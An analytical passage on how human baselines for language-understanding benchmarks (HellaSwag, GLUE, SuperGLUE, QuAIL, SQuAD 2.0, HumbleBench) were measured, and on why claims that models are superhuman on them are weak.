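That is a rise of 34 points, far more than the 6 points the Winograd organisers gained by picking their clearest problems. Part of it came from replacing endings that people found realistic, which repaired broken items. The rest came from keeping only items on which workers were likely to choose the gold label. This also removed situations whose real outcome surprises people, so 95.6% is a poor estimate of how well people predict what happens next in a video.

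The 95.6% comes from 200 video items and 200 WikiHow items. Five workers voted on each, and the vote was right on 94% of the video items and 96.5% of the WikiHow items. The researchers weighted the two scores by each kind's share of the test set, about 35% and 65%. The standard error is about 1 point, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 93.5% to 97.5%.

All ten human scores in the paper's results table come from these two measurements, including the separate scores for activities that appear in the training items and activities that don't. The researchers calculated the scores for these two groups from the mix of video and WikiHow items in each, so the near-identical results (95.6% and 95.7% on the test set) aren't evidence that people handle familiar and unfamiliar activities equally well.

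As with WinoGrande, the vote gives only a range for the average HellaSwag worker's score, from about 82% if workers' errors are independent to 95.6% if they all make the same errors. In SWAG, the vote of five scored about 5 points higher than the average worker. If the gain was the same in HellaSwag, the typical worker scored about 90%.

### What auditors found in the items

Surge AI, which sells data labelling and so has some interest in finding bad data, had its annotators check 300 random HellaSwag items. They flagged 107 (36%), either because another ending seemed at least as good as the gold label or because a reader could rule out some wrong ending without reading the question. The second flaw makes an item too easy but leaves its gold label correct, so the 36% is not an error rate, though people often repeat it as one.

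One of the flagged items describes men playing lacrosse on a green field while people watch. In the ending labeled correct, they run from side to side of the "ield", trying to score. In an ending labeled wrong, they run around in a field playing lacrosse, which fits at least as well and has no typo.

Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to annotate all 10,042 items of the validation set, which most developers use for testing. The model chose a different best ending from the labelled one in 1.1% of items and found more than one correct ending in 8.0%. Multiple correct endings were more common in the video items (11.7%) than in the WikiHow items (6.2%). The model also found wrong endings with nonsensical phrases in 85.1% of items.

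The prompt told Gemini which answer was supposed to be correct, which probably made it less likely to name another, so 1.1% may be too low. The 8.0% is also uncertain. Two human annotators reviewed 100 of the items, and the extra endings they considered equally good hardly overlapped with each other's or with Gemini's. Chizhov and colleagues considered this judgment too subjective to use in their later analysis.

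The two annotators also chose the same best ending on only 86 of the 100 items. If each item has one right answer, at most one of them was right on each of the other 14, so their average accuracy across the 100 items was at most 93%. This rough check used only two people, but it fits the estimate that individuals score several points below the official 95.6%.

The nonsensical endings affect what the models' scores mean. Chizhov and colleagues found that deleting the question left an average of 68% of models' predictions unchanged. All ten models they tested without the question got the same 18% of items right. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, masked every word of the question for three small models. The models' average accuracy on HellaSwag fell from 73.3% to 58.0%, but on CommonsenseQA, another multiple-choice benchmark, it fell from 83.4%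 to 26.7%, close to guessing. Neither study tested people without the question, so there is no comparable human score.

### Models above the human baseline

In 2019, Zellers and colleagues extrapolated from existing models to estimate that human-level performance on HellaSwag would take about a billion hours of computing on one graphics card, unless algorithms improved. At the start of December 2026, eight of the 51 models on LLM Reference's *HellaSwag* leaderboard scored above the human baseline of 95.6%. The top four scores, 97.6% to 99.1%, come from runs that posed each item as a choice among the listed options, and are not directly comparable with the rest. The best score in the more usual set-up, where the model first sees ten worked examples, is 96.4%.

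A score of 96.4% is within the uncertainty of the human baseline, so that model and a vote of five crowdworkers are about equal. The scores above 98% are clearly higher, and a little strange given the audit figures. If Gemini's annotations are roughly right, a reader with perfect judgment who picked at random between equally good endings would lose about 4 points on the items with two correct endings and another 1.1 on the items with the wrong gold label, and would score about 95%. A model at 99% must be choosing the official ending on most of those items too. Better common sense can't explain that part of its score. On the lacrosse item, for example, common sense doesn't favour the ending with the typing error. The model may have learned the style of real captions, or it may have seen the items during training.

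## GLUE and SuperGLUE: briefly trained crowdworkers and claims of superhuman performance

SWAG and HellaSwag each test one skill. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a benchmark from 2018, averages a model's scores on nine language tests into one number. SuperGLUE, released in May 2019, does the same with eight harder tests. Both have a public leaderboard that includes a human score. Models passed the human score on GLUE by July 2019 and on SuperGLUE around New Year 2021. The SuperGLUE result led to headlines about AI beating people at language understanding.

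Most of the tests have little to do with common sense. They ask, for example, whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one statement follows from another. Four of them do test it:

- WNLI, in GLUE, turns Winograd schemas into pairs of sentences. The second sentence replaces the pronoun with one of the nouns, and the model decides whether it follows from the first.
- WSC, in SuperGLUE, uses similar sentences and asks whether a marked pronoun refers to a marked noun.
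- COPA, in SuperGLUE, gives a situation and two possible causes or effects. For "My body cast a shadow over the grass", the possible causes are "The sun was rising" and "The grass was cut".
- ReCoRD, in SuperGLUE, gives a news passage and a later sentence from the same article with a name missing. The model picks the name from those in the passage.

### Twenty practice items

Nangia and Bowman measured human performance on GLUE in spring 2019 to find out how much room models had to improve. They hired crowdworkers through the platform Hybrid. For each test, workers read brief instructions and answered 20 practice items, and could click a button to reveal the gold labels. Those who got at least 65% right could go on to the real items. The threshold was deliberately low, and it can't have kept many people out, because the platform let workers change their answers after seeing the labels. Five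 workers then answered each of 500 random items from each test (145 for WNLI), and the majority vote became the human answer. Pay for this stage averaged $17 an hour.

The human average was 87.1. BERT scored 80.5, and BigBird, a variant of BERT that led the leaderboard at the time, scored 83.9. People outscored both models on six of the nine tests.

The largest gap by far was on WNLI, where people scored 95.9 and both models scored 65.1, the score for always giving the most common answer. WNLI accounts for all of the human lead over BigBird, which was 3.2 points. Its 30.8-point gap, averaged over the nine tests, adds 3.4 points to that lead. On the other eight tests, BigBird was ahead by an average of about a quarter of a point.

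So in May 2019 common sense still separated people from the best model on GLUE, though the way WNLI was built explains part of the gap. Sentences from its small training set often reappear in the development set (the items used to tune a model) with a different second sentence and the opposite label, so a model that memorised the training items could do worse than chance. In the months after the human baseline appeared, researchers got models to 90.4 on WNLI by training them on extra Winograd-style material.

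### What 364,000 examples teach

Crowdworkers trailed the models by the most on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), which asks whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. The workers matched 80.4% of the gold labels and BERT matched 89.3%. It seems unlikely that BERT scored higher because it understood the questions better, since it had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs and the workers had seen 20.

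Quora's labels follow a convention that is hard to guess. "How do you prepare for a job interview?" and "How do I prepare for my first job interview?" count as duplicates. But a question about which European countries offer Indians mostly free university education does not count as a duplicate of one about which countries offer free education to Indian students. In both pairs one question is narrower than the other, and a worker cannot tell from careful reading which pair Quora's labellers would accept. Nangia and Bowman had no access to the material behind the dataset and found it difficult to write short instructions that fitted the labels.

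They also trained BERT on fewer examples, which gives a rough way to separate the convention from the underlying skill. On QQP, BERT scored 77.8 with 1,000 examples and 82.2 with 5,000, so it needed somewhere between 1,000 and 5,000 labelled pairs to match people who had seen 20. On another paraphrase test, BERT beat people by 4.6 points after training on all 3,700 examples but trailed them by 2.3 after training on 1,000.

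Two other tests show the skill people already have before any training. In both, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but one has 393,000 training examples and the other has 2,500. People scored about the same on both (92.0 and 93.6), while BERT scored 86.7 on the test with more training examples and 70.1 on the other.

A score on any of these tests depends on both the ability to work out an answer and knowledge of how the labellers decided doubtful cases. That knowledge matters little on WNLI, because the Winograd designers removed the doubtful cases they noticed. It matters a lot on QQP, so a model's lead there is weak evidence about reasoning.

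### Linguists and crowdworkers on grammar

GLUE's grammar test, CoLA, allows a comparison between crowdworkers and subject specialists. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman built it from 10,657 example sentences in linguistics publications (*Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, 2018). The gold label is usually the original author's judgment of whether the sentence is acceptable English. Scores measure correlation with the gold labels, where 0 means no correlation and 100 means a perfect match.

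Five linguistics doctoral students, all native speakers, judged 200 of the sentences, and their majority vote scored 71.3. The vote of five crowdworkers scored 66.4. Nangia and Bowman attributed the 4.9-point difference to expertise and saw it as a sign that people could do better than their crowdworker baseline.

That may be right, but the comparison is loose. The students judged 200 sentences from the development sets, and the crowdworkers judged 500 different ones from the test set. With samples of this size, the standard error of the difference is roughly 6 points, so chance could explain all of it. The two groups also had somewhat different tasks. The crowdworkers had to decide whether a native speaker had produced the sentence, which is not quite what linguists mean by acceptability. For example, linguists accept "The men would have been all working", but a layperson could easily take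 it for a learner's mistake.

The students' result is more informative. Even their majority vote contradicted 13% of the gold labels. Warstadt and colleagues estimate that errors in scanning the publications account for one or two of those percentage points, and attribute the rest to missing context or to differences in dialect between the students and the original authors. An individual student agreed with the group's vote 93% of the time but with the gold labels, which other specialists had written, only 86% of the time. The 93% figure is slightly inflated because each student's answer is part of the vote.

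Models later outscored the students too. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (Shavrina and Malykh, 2021) lists leaderboard scores from May 2021, including one model's 74.8 on CoLA. From about 8,500 labelled training sentences, the model probably learned which kinds of sentence the linguists whose judgments CoLA uses tend to mark as wrong, rather than more English grammar than a linguistics doctoral student knows.

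### Items on which all five workers agreed

Nangia and Bowman tried to remove the effect of unclear instructions by keeping only the items on which all five workers gave the same answer. On these items the human average rose to 93.7 and BERT's rose to 83.5, so the human lead grew from 6.6 points to 10.2.

They reasoned that workers disagree on an item either because the instructions don't settle the answer or because the item is hard. BERT had learned the labeling conventions from its training data, so it should struggle only with the hard items. If removing the items workers disagreed on raised people's scores more than BERT's, unclear instructions must have been lowering people's scores. With those items removed, people went from 4.6 points behind BERT to 1.3 ahead on the paraphrase test, and their deficit on QQP shrank from 8.9 points to 3.1.

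This filter has the same flaw as the selection of the 2016 Winograd problems, since it picks items using the same answers that are then scored. Suppose five workers are each right on 80% of two-option items, independently, and a model is right on 94%. The workers' majority vote is then also right on 94%. All five agree on about a third of the items, and on those the vote is right 99.9% of the time, while the model is still right on 94%. The filter therefore creates a 6-point human lead even when no instructions are unclear.

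The QQP result holds despite this objection, because the bias favours people and they still scored lower than BERT. When all five workers agreed about a pair of questions, the gold label differed from their answer about 11% of the time, and BERT matched the gold label more often than they did. All five workers may have reasoned poorly in these cases, but a better explanation is that the labels follow a different rule from the one the workers used.

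### SuperGLUE's human baseline

By early July 2019 a model had scored 88.4 on GLUE, beating a human baseline that was less than two months old. For *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) looked for tests that were beyond current models but that most college-educated English speakers could solve. They collected about 30 proposals, tried BERT and crowdworkers on the suitable ones, and dropped those on which people did little or no better than BERT. They dropped PAWS, a paraphrase test, because BERT scored 91.9 and crowdworkers scored 84. When SuperGLUE was released, people scored 89.8 and the best model they tested scored 71.5, a gap that was partly a result of this selection.

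SuperGLUE's procedure was close to GLUE's, with a stricter entry test. Workers answered up to 30 practice items and checked each answer against the gold label. To continue, they had to complete at least five and score at or above the median of all workers. A median cutoff excludes up to half of the workers whatever their ability and, like SWAG's screening, probably raises the baseline. Five workers then answered 100 random items from each test set (all 146 for WSC), and their majority vote counted as the human answer. Pay averaged $23.75 an hour.

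The vote matched every gold label on COPA and WSC, but the typical worker may still have made mistakes. In Bender's study of the original Winograd sentences, individual crowdworkers were right 92.1% of the time. If five such workers made mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right on 99.6% of items and would get all 146 WSC items right about half the time. The Wilson intervals for the two perfect scores are about 96 to 100 for COPA and about 97 to 100 for WSC.

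Wang and colleagues measured only four of the eight human scores themselves and took the rest, including the one for ReCoRD, from earlier papers. To build ReCoRD, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018) first removed every item that a standard reading program could answer. Crowdworkers then found the right name in only about half of the 244,000 items that remained. An item could enter the test set only if two workers had both given the gold answer. A third worker then answered each of the 10,000 test items, and 91.3% of those answers matched the gold answer. This is agreement filtering again, and without it the human baseline would have been nearer 50%. On many of the items that the third worker missed, two names in the passage fitted equally well.

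### A lead of half a point

In October 2019, Google's T5 came within a point of the human average. At the end of December 2020, a single version of Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 89.9, just above the human average of 89.8, and a combination of several versions reached 90.3 a week later. The table compares that combined model with people on each test. For tests with two measures, the score is their average.

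| Test | How people's answers became one score | People | DeBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COPA (causes and effects) | vote of five, 100 items | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| WSC (pronouns) | vote of five, 146 items | 100.0 | 95.9 |
| ReCoRD (missing names) | one worker per item, 10,000 items | 91.5 | 94.3 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | vote of five, 100 items | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| CB (is the speaker committed to a claim?) | vote of five, 100 items | 97.4 | 96.7 |
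| MultiRC (questions with several right answers) | vote of four, 166 questions | 66.9 | 76.0 |
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | vote of five, 500 items | 93.6 | 93.2 |
| WiC (same word, same meaning?) | average of four individual scores, 100 items each | 80.0 | 77.5 |
| Average | | 89.8 | 90.3 |

People were still ahead on five of the eight tests, including two of the three commonsense tests. DeBERTa's advantage on MultiRC added 1.1 points to its average relative to people, more than twice its overall lead. Without that test, people would have been ahead by about 0.7 points. The T5 paper, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), had already raised the possibility that the scoring rules for MultiRC and ReCoRD favour machine-made answers, because T5 beat people by a wide margin on those two tests but clearly lost to them on COPA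 and WSC.

The half-point gap is also smaller than the standard error of the human average, which is roughly 0.6 because the samples of items were small. If the workers' vote had been right on 93 of the 100 BoolQ items instead of 89, which is within the Wilson interval, people and DeBERTa would have tied.

Microsoft titled its announcement "Microsoft DeBERTa surpasses human performance on the SuperGLUE benchmark". The accompanying paper, *DeBERTa* (2020), was more careful, stating that the model was "by no means" at a human level of language understanding because people can solve a new task with little or no demonstration. AI Index (2021), an annual survey of the field, also noted that the model's average score had passed the human average, but that it had not passed the human score on every test. VentureBeat's article *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*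 covered DeBERTa together with a Google model that had also just passed the baseline.

Shavrina and Malykh argued that people were still first, because the ordinary average is the wrong way to combine such different scores. They used the geometric and harmonic means, which penalise low scores more heavily, and people came first on both. But this ranking depends on two diagnostic sets in their table that don't count towards the official score. With the diagnostics included, people lead even on the ordinary average (89.4 to 88.3), but on the eight official tests alone, DeBERTa leads on both the ordinary average and the geometric mean.

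The gap in average score widened later. Vega v2, the model in *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* (2022), reached 91.3 in October 2022, and its 1.5-point lead over the human baseline is harder to attribute to the sampling of items. It scored 99.4 on COPA (three wrong answers out of 500) and 98.6 on WSC (two out of 146). No model could be "superhuman" on either test, because the human baseline was already 100.

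### The case against the human baselines

Declerck and colleagues give the fullest criticism of these comparisons. They examined the human scores in SuperGLUE and in SQuAD, a reading test, and concluded that claims of superhuman performance had no adequate basis, though some of their objections are stronger than others.

They say the most glaring problem is that people and models answered different items. On BoolQ, people answered 100 of the 3,245 test items. But Wang and colleagues drew those items at random, so the sample does not systematically favour people or models. The small sample does make the human score less precise, which matters a lot for a lead of half a point and much less for MultiRC, where the gap is large and people answered the whole test set.

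The mixture of methods for combining answers is a more serious fault, because it pushes the score in a known direction. As the table shows, most of the human scores are votes, while WiC's is an average of individuals and ReCoRD's comes from one worker per item. Voting on ReCoRD would have erased DeBERTa's January 2021 lead if it had scored only 4 points higher than one worker per item. It's unclear whether voting would have raised the score that much, since it doesn't help when two names fit equally well.

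Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour for the crowdworkers on ReCoRD to $23.75 for those Wang and colleagues hired, and the rate for MultiRC is unknown. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may explain some of the poor human scores. That is plausible for ReCoRD, where the worst-paid workers had long passages to read, but nobody tested the same items at two pay rates, so the effect could be large or close to zero.

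Declerck and colleagues also found faulty gold labels. In one BoolQ item, the gold answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is yes, even though the passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. One MultiRC item marks "Mass of the object" as right and "The object's mass" as wrong. Declerck and colleagues chose these examples by hand from tests with suspiciously low human scores, so the examples don't give an error rate. None of them comes from COPA, WSC or ReCoRD.

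Random labelling errors lower human and model scores equally. Errors lower human scores more only when they follow a pattern that a model can learn in training. Declerck and colleagues suspect such a pattern in CB, where a statement is usually labelled true if it appears word for word in the passage and false if "don't think" comes before it. They expect this to confuse people, but it evidently didn't confuse the crowdworkers much, since their vote was correct on 98.9% of the CB items.

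Their best evidence on labels is a small experiment on WiC. They gave six of its items to 25 people at a language technology conference in Copenhagen, and most participants rejected the gold label on three of the six. For example, "fall" is labeled as having the same meaning in "fall asleep" and "she fell to pieces", but 17 of the 24 people who answered disagreed. Six items are too few to show how common such cases are, but they suggest that the 80% human baseline on WiC partly reflects the dictionaries behind the labels.

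Their last complaint is that several tests lack public documentation of how many people took part, where they came from or what instructions they had.

Besides better pay and training, shared test items and published individual answers, Declerck and colleagues want benchmark makers to:

- report how many annotators they hired and how, with their nationality, languages, expertise and pay
- describe the training and guidelines, the number of annotators per item and the rule for combining answers
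- keep text from the same documents out of both training and test sets, balance easy and hard items, and replace test items from time to time
- add human judgments to automatic scoring
- ask both annotators and models to explain their answers

Explanations from annotators would probably help most with the problem of conventions. If five people agree on an answer other than the gold label and give the same sensible reason, the label is probably wrong. Explanations from models are less useful for this because, as Declerck and colleagues acknowledge, they don't necessarily reflect how the model reached its answer.

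### A conservative estimate

The baselines look better when judged by their purpose. Nangia and Bowman, who called theirs "a conservative estimate of human performance" in their title, wanted to know whether models still had room to improve, and a low estimate is safe for that. A model that scores below people who have had 20 practice items still has room to improve, and one that scores above them may too, because people with more practice might do better. Wang and colleagues also called their human scores conservative, and warned that they depended on the clarity of the instructions and on the workers' engagement and ability. Nangia and Bowman also used one method for all nine tests and had the GLUE organisers score the human answers against the hidden labels, which was an improvement on the scattered human scores available before.

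The baseline is "conservative", though, only when compared with well-trained people working as a panel. It probably overstates how well a typical individual would do, because it is a vote of five people. The gain from voting can be small, since the linguistics students' vote on CoLA was only 1.6 points better than their average individual score, but neither GLUE nor SuperGLUE has an individual average for most of its tests. A model that scored 86 on GLUE in 2019 would have been below the human baseline but might still have done better than most of the workers.

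The critics don't claim to have shown that people are better. Declerck and colleagues write in their limitations section that, without results from properly designed comparisons, they "cannot even claim the opposite", and they leave that work to others.

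## QuAIL: when "not enough information" can be the right answer

In most of the commonsense tests so far, one of the ordinary options is always right. QuAIL, a reading test from 2020, gives three ordinary options and a fourth, "not enough information", which is the gold label for about one question in nine. People were bad at knowing when to choose it. Two volunteers often disagreed with the question writers about the unanswerable questions when these were mixed with questions that call for common sense. Agreement on the same unanswerable questions was much higher when the commonsense questions were left out.

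### Four things "don't know" can mean

A person who chooses an unknown-answer option can mean any of these:

- "I don't know." The person lacks knowledge that others may have, such as what styrofoam is.
- "The item is ambiguous." The wording allows two readings, as in "Frank was pleased when Bill said that he was the winner".
- "The text doesn't settle it." The question is clear, but the information is missing. A story about John may never mention his brother's name.
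- "None of the options is right." The question has an answer, but the list doesn't include it.

"None of the options is right" is the easiest of these to use as a gold label, because test makers can take an ordinary item and replace its right answer with a wrong one. "The text doesn't settle it" can also be a gold label, as long as the makers decide how much outside knowledge readers may bring. Ambiguity can be one if the makers wrote the item to be ambiguous, as the makers of *WSC+* did. "I don't know" can't be a gold label, because it describes the person and not the item. (The "not sure" rating that comes up later, with TG-CSR and ComVE, is closest to this meaning.)

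Whether a text gives enough information to answer a question depends on what the reader already knows. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (Davis, 2021) recommends the reply "I can't judge" when someone else might be able to answer, and "I don't think it's possible to tell" when nobody could. Many Americans who read that Union forces met a Confederate army at the Battle of Olustee can name the war, although the sentence doesn't. Fewer could do so from a similar sentence about the Battle of White Mountain, but Czech readers might.

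Benchmarks often lump these meanings together. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) sorts the reasons for not answering into six groups, including false premises, outdated information and matters of personal taste, but it scores every kind of non-answer alike, so a bare "I don't know" gets the same score as an explanation of what is missing.

### Two volunteers and 180 questions

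Rogers, Kovaleva and colleagues built QuAIL to cover the range of uncertainty that people deal with every day (*Getting Closer to AI Complete Question Answering*, 2020). Their example is buying a laptop. You can read the technical details on the product page and work out from a photo how you will look on video calls, but you can't know how the keyboard feels until you type on it.

QuAIL uses 800 passages of 300 to 350 words from fiction, news, blogs and personal stories. Crowdworkers wrote about 15,000 questions of nine types. Three types ask about things the text states: facts, the order of events, and who did what. Five need world knowledge: causes, people's qualities, their beliefs, what happens next, and how long something took. Questions of the ninth type are unanswerable, and their writers had to make all three options other than "not enough information" plausible.

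In one passage, three hunters kill a beast that has bitten one of them, Ranur. The leader then shoots Ranur through the heart, and Ranur falls face first to the ground. One question asks when Ranur probably died, and the gold label is "instantly". Another asks what was done with his body, and the gold label is "not enough information". The other options are that it was burned to avoid spreading disease, left with the beast's corpse, or buried.

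Two volunteers answered a sample of 180 questions, 20 of each type. They were native English speakers but not linguists, so they count as laypeople here, and QuAIL has no expert score. Rogers and colleagues avoided crowdworkers because, in pilot tests, some didn't take the time to look for answers that weren't obvious. That choice is reasonable, but it means the human baseline rests on two careful people.

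The volunteers worked under three conditions. The mixed condition included all nine question types, the second only the text-based and unanswerable questions, and the third only the world-knowledge questions. In the third, "Given these options, I would rather not guess" replaced the unknown-answer option.

The human scores are Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between the volunteers' choices and the question writers' answers, so they are not percentages. If each of the four options is correct equally often, a score of $\alpha$ corresponds to agreement on roughly $25 + 75\alpha$ percent of the questions. The table includes this conversion for the mixed condition. BERT's scores come from a later rerun by the same group, reported in Text Machine Lab's *Question Answering for Artificial Intelligence (QuAIL)* (2020).

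| Question type | People, mixed (alpha) | People, separated (alpha) | People, mixed (rough % agreement) | BERT (% right) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order of events | 0.66 | 0.67 | 75 | 59 |
| Who did what | 0.70 | 0.79 | 78 | 59 |
| Facts | 0.75 | 0.82 | 81 | 60 |
| Causes | 0.76 | 0.86 | 82 | 64 |
| What happens next | 0.53 | 0.62 | 65 | 52 |
| Duration | 0.32 | 0.37 | 49 | 61 |
| People's qualities | 0.67 | 0.78 | 75 | 49 |
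| Beliefs | 0.62 | 0.85 | 72 | 56 |
| Unanswerable | 0.25 | 0.83 | 44 | 69 |
| All | 0.60 | 0.78 (text and unanswerable), 0.70 (world knowledge) | 70 | 59 |

Agreement on the unanswerable questions rose from 0.25 to 0.83 when the world-knowledge questions were absent. The sample was small, with twenty questions and two people, but the 0.25 is probably not a fluke. Rogers and colleagues repeated the mixed condition with 180 reworded questions and found nearly the same overall agreement (0.61), again with chance-level results on unanswerable questions and on durations.

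The questions were the same in both conditions, so flawed questions can't explain the change, though they do limit agreement in every condition. Of 180 questions checked, all made by the method used for three-quarters of the passages, about 17% had faulty answers, and most of these had more than one right option. Neither account makes clear whether the same volunteers worked through the questions more than once. If they did, practice might explain part of the change.

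### Two explanations that point in opposite directions

Rogers and colleagues concluded that the volunteers treated world-knowledge questions as unanswerable and were unwilling to guess. This fits the drop on questions about beliefs, from 0.85 to 0.62. But people who choose "not enough information" too often should do well on questions where it is the gold label, and the volunteers did worst on those.

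In its later account, Text Machine Lab suggests that people dislike admitting they don't know something, and so guess on unanswerable questions. This explanation fits the 0.25 much better. The lab also proposes mental fatigue, since borderline judgments are tiring. Fatigue should make people worse towards the end of a session, which would be easy to check with the individual answers in order.

The volunteers may well have made both mistakes. The option is difficult because common sense lets a reader guess confidently at something the text doesn't state. The passage doesn't say that Ranur died instantly, but an arrow through the heart makes it a very good guess. A reader could also reason that the leader shot Ranur because the bite was dangerous, and would therefore burn the body. That guess is weaker, and the question writer evidently thought it too weak to count, but the two guesses aren't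 sharply different in kind.

Suppose two readers both think that burning is 60% likely. One requires a likelihood of at least 50% to answer and chooses "burned", while the other requires at least 70% and chooses "not enough information". They understand the story equally well, but only one matches the gold label. Which one depends on the question writer's threshold, which readers can't learn from an instruction to choose the answer "you think is correct".

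Separating the question types mostly removes this problem. With only text-based and unanswerable questions, readers can check whether the passage contains the answer. With only world-knowledge questions, they can nearly always guess. When the types are mixed, readers have to judge where the question writers drew the line between a reasonable guess and not enough information, and they could easily be too cautious on one question and too bold on the next. Questions about duration stayed hard even when separated (0.37), either because people have different ideas about how long things take or because they are more reluctant to guess durations.

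### What the models' lead on unanswerable questions is worth

Text Machine Lab compared the volunteers' alphas with BERT's accuracy and described BERT as close to people in many categories. BERT seemed close partly because alpha and accuracy are different scales. The volunteers' overall alpha of 0.60 corresponds to about 70% agreement, well above BERT's 58.7% accuracy. BERT was ahead only on durations and unanswerable questions.

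BERT outscored humans on unanswerable questions, about 69% to 44%, but its score is inconsistent. It got 54% in the original paper and 69% in the rerun, and another table in the rerun's write-up lists 31%. TriAN, a model that draws on a database of everyday facts, got 65%.

Text Machine Lab suggested that machines might be "superhuman" here because they don't get tired. A simpler explanation is that the volunteers had to guess when the question writers tended to count "not enough information" as the right answer, while the models could learn this from thousands of labelled training questions, much as BERT learned Quora's rules for duplicate questions.

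Models may get some unanswerable questions right without judging the evidence. The best early system on these questions, at 66%, was a crude program that averaged numerical representations of the words and picked the option most similar to the passage and question. It scored 22% on the whole test, which is worse than random guessing. Rogers and colleagues also noticed that the unanswerable questions crowdworkers wrote were mostly factual or about who did what, so a model could learn to ignore "not enough information" whenever a question is about duration.

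### Scoring a "don't know"

An unknown-answer option also complicates the human baseline on tests where it is never the gold label. Suppose a person takes a test of 100 items with four options each, answers 80 of them, gets 76 right and marks the other 20 "don't know". There are three common ways to score this:

| Treatment of "don't know" | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as wrong | 76 / 100 | 76% |
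| Drop from the test | 76 / 80 | 95% |
| Credit at chance | (76 + 20 × 0.25) / 100 | 81% |

A model that has to answer every item and gets 85% would beat the person under two of the rules and lose by 10 points under the other.

The 76% score is unfair to the person because the model's score includes lucky guesses. The 2016 Winograd tests had this problem with their "X" option. The 95% covers only the items the person felt able to answer, which are probably the easier ones, but it is a fair comparison if the model is scored on the same 80 items. For the whole test, the 81% is the closest match, though it is probably still too low because people who "don't know" can often rule out some options. If the person could eliminate two options on each of the 20 remaining items, guessing would add 10 points instead of 5, which would raise the score to 86% and erase the model's lead.

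It would be better to ask people for their best guess on every item and, separately, whether they are sure. Researchers could then calculate all of these scores from the same answers.

The score changes again if "don't know" is sometimes the right answer. If the gold label for 12 of the 20 items were "not enough information", the person would earn those 12 points and score 88%. A model that couldn't choose that option would get all 12 wrong.

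### SQuAD 2.0: no guessing allowed

SQuAD 2.0, from 2018, avoids QuAIL's problem by not allowing answers based on common sense. The answer must be a stretch of words in the passage, and a question without one is unanswerable. For *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) paid crowdworkers to write more than 50,000 unanswerable questions about passages from SQuAD 1.1. Each passage had to contain something that looked like an answer. One passage mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 and an unnamed 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales. A crowdworker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty, and the tempting wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

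Other crowdworkers then highlighted an answer to each question or marked it unanswerable. Unlike QuAIL's workers, who were instructed to pick the correct option, they were told to expect both answerable and unanswerable questions in every passage. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and took a majority vote, breaking ties in favour of answering, which slightly biases the combined human answer against "unanswerable".

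The human baseline on SQuAD 2.0 was 89.5 on F1, a score that gives partial credit for overlapping words, compared with 91.2 on SQuAD 1.1. The unanswerable questions probably lower an individual's score by more than this 1.7-point gap, because the SQuAD 1.1 figure comes from one person's answers and the SQuAD 2.0 figure from a vote. The human exact-match score rose from 82.3 on SQuAD 1.1 to 86.9 on SQuAD 2.0. This is presumably in part because about half of the SQuAD 2.0 questions are unanswerable, and a person who correctly marks one gets full credit without having to highlight exactly the right words.

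When people wrongly answered an unanswerable question, they gave exactly the planted answer 46% of the time, a little less often than the models (49% to 55%). Some of the other "errors" came from flaws in the benchmark. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that 7 of 100 supposedly unanswerable questions had an answer in the passage. Vendrow and colleagues later found that many of these questions were ambiguous or nonsensical, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which a worker wrote by changing "is" to "isn't".

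### "None of the above" also needs a judgment

Readers still have to decide when an answer is good enough if "none of the above" replaces "not enough information". Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, give an example from biology. A question gives the definition of a fetus, and its options include "a fetus" and "an embryo". If "none of the above" replaces "a fetus", a reader could reasonably settle for "an embryo", the previous stage. Tam and colleagues excluded items like this. On the remaining items, the scores of 28 language models typically fell by 30% to 50% when "none of the above" was the right answer. Students' average score also fell, from 61% to 42%, in an education study that Tam and colleagues cite.

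For everyday events the judgment is even harder, because many answers are somewhat plausible. In *Complex Reasoning over Logical Queries on Commonsense Knowledge Graphs*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2024) generated questions from a database of everyday causes and effects and had three crowdworkers label each one. The workers could choose "None of the answers are correct", which became the gold label if no option won a majority. They could also report that the context didn't make sense, and the researchers discarded those items. Separating the two options is sensible, because a question can be a legitimate test item without a correct answer among its options, but not if its context is meaningless.

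The workers had passed a strict entry test, which 53 of 120 candidates got through, but they agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement on the same scale as alpha) of 0.445. The researchers decided the labels for the items with the most disagreement themselves. They published human scores for five other commonsense benchmarks but none for their own, so there is no human baseline for the best model's 64%. Scoring the same workers wouldn't have provided one, because their votes had set most of the gold labels.

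### HumbleBench: people were more willing to reject every option

*Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports a human baseline for HumbleBench, a benchmark of questions about photographs. The last of the five options is always "none of the above", which is right for about 15% of the questions. Five annotators with university degrees in subjects from finance to biology each answered 100 questions. Together they covered 300 different questions. Half of each person's questions were ordinary. In the other half, the researchers had replaced the right answer with a false one, so "none of the above" was always correct.

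On the ordinary items, people scored 68.0%, below the best model's 75.6%. When one of the concrete options was right, people chose it 68.1% of the time, compared with up to 81.4% for the models. People did better than the models when "none of the above" was right, choosing it 67.5% of the time, compared with at most 52.5% for the models.

The 67.5% comes from only 40 answers, and its Wilson interval is about 52% to 80%. People chose "none of the above" on 62% of the altered items. The 20 open-source models averaged 24%, though one reached 61%. The models' version was slightly easier because it removed the right answer without adding a new false one.

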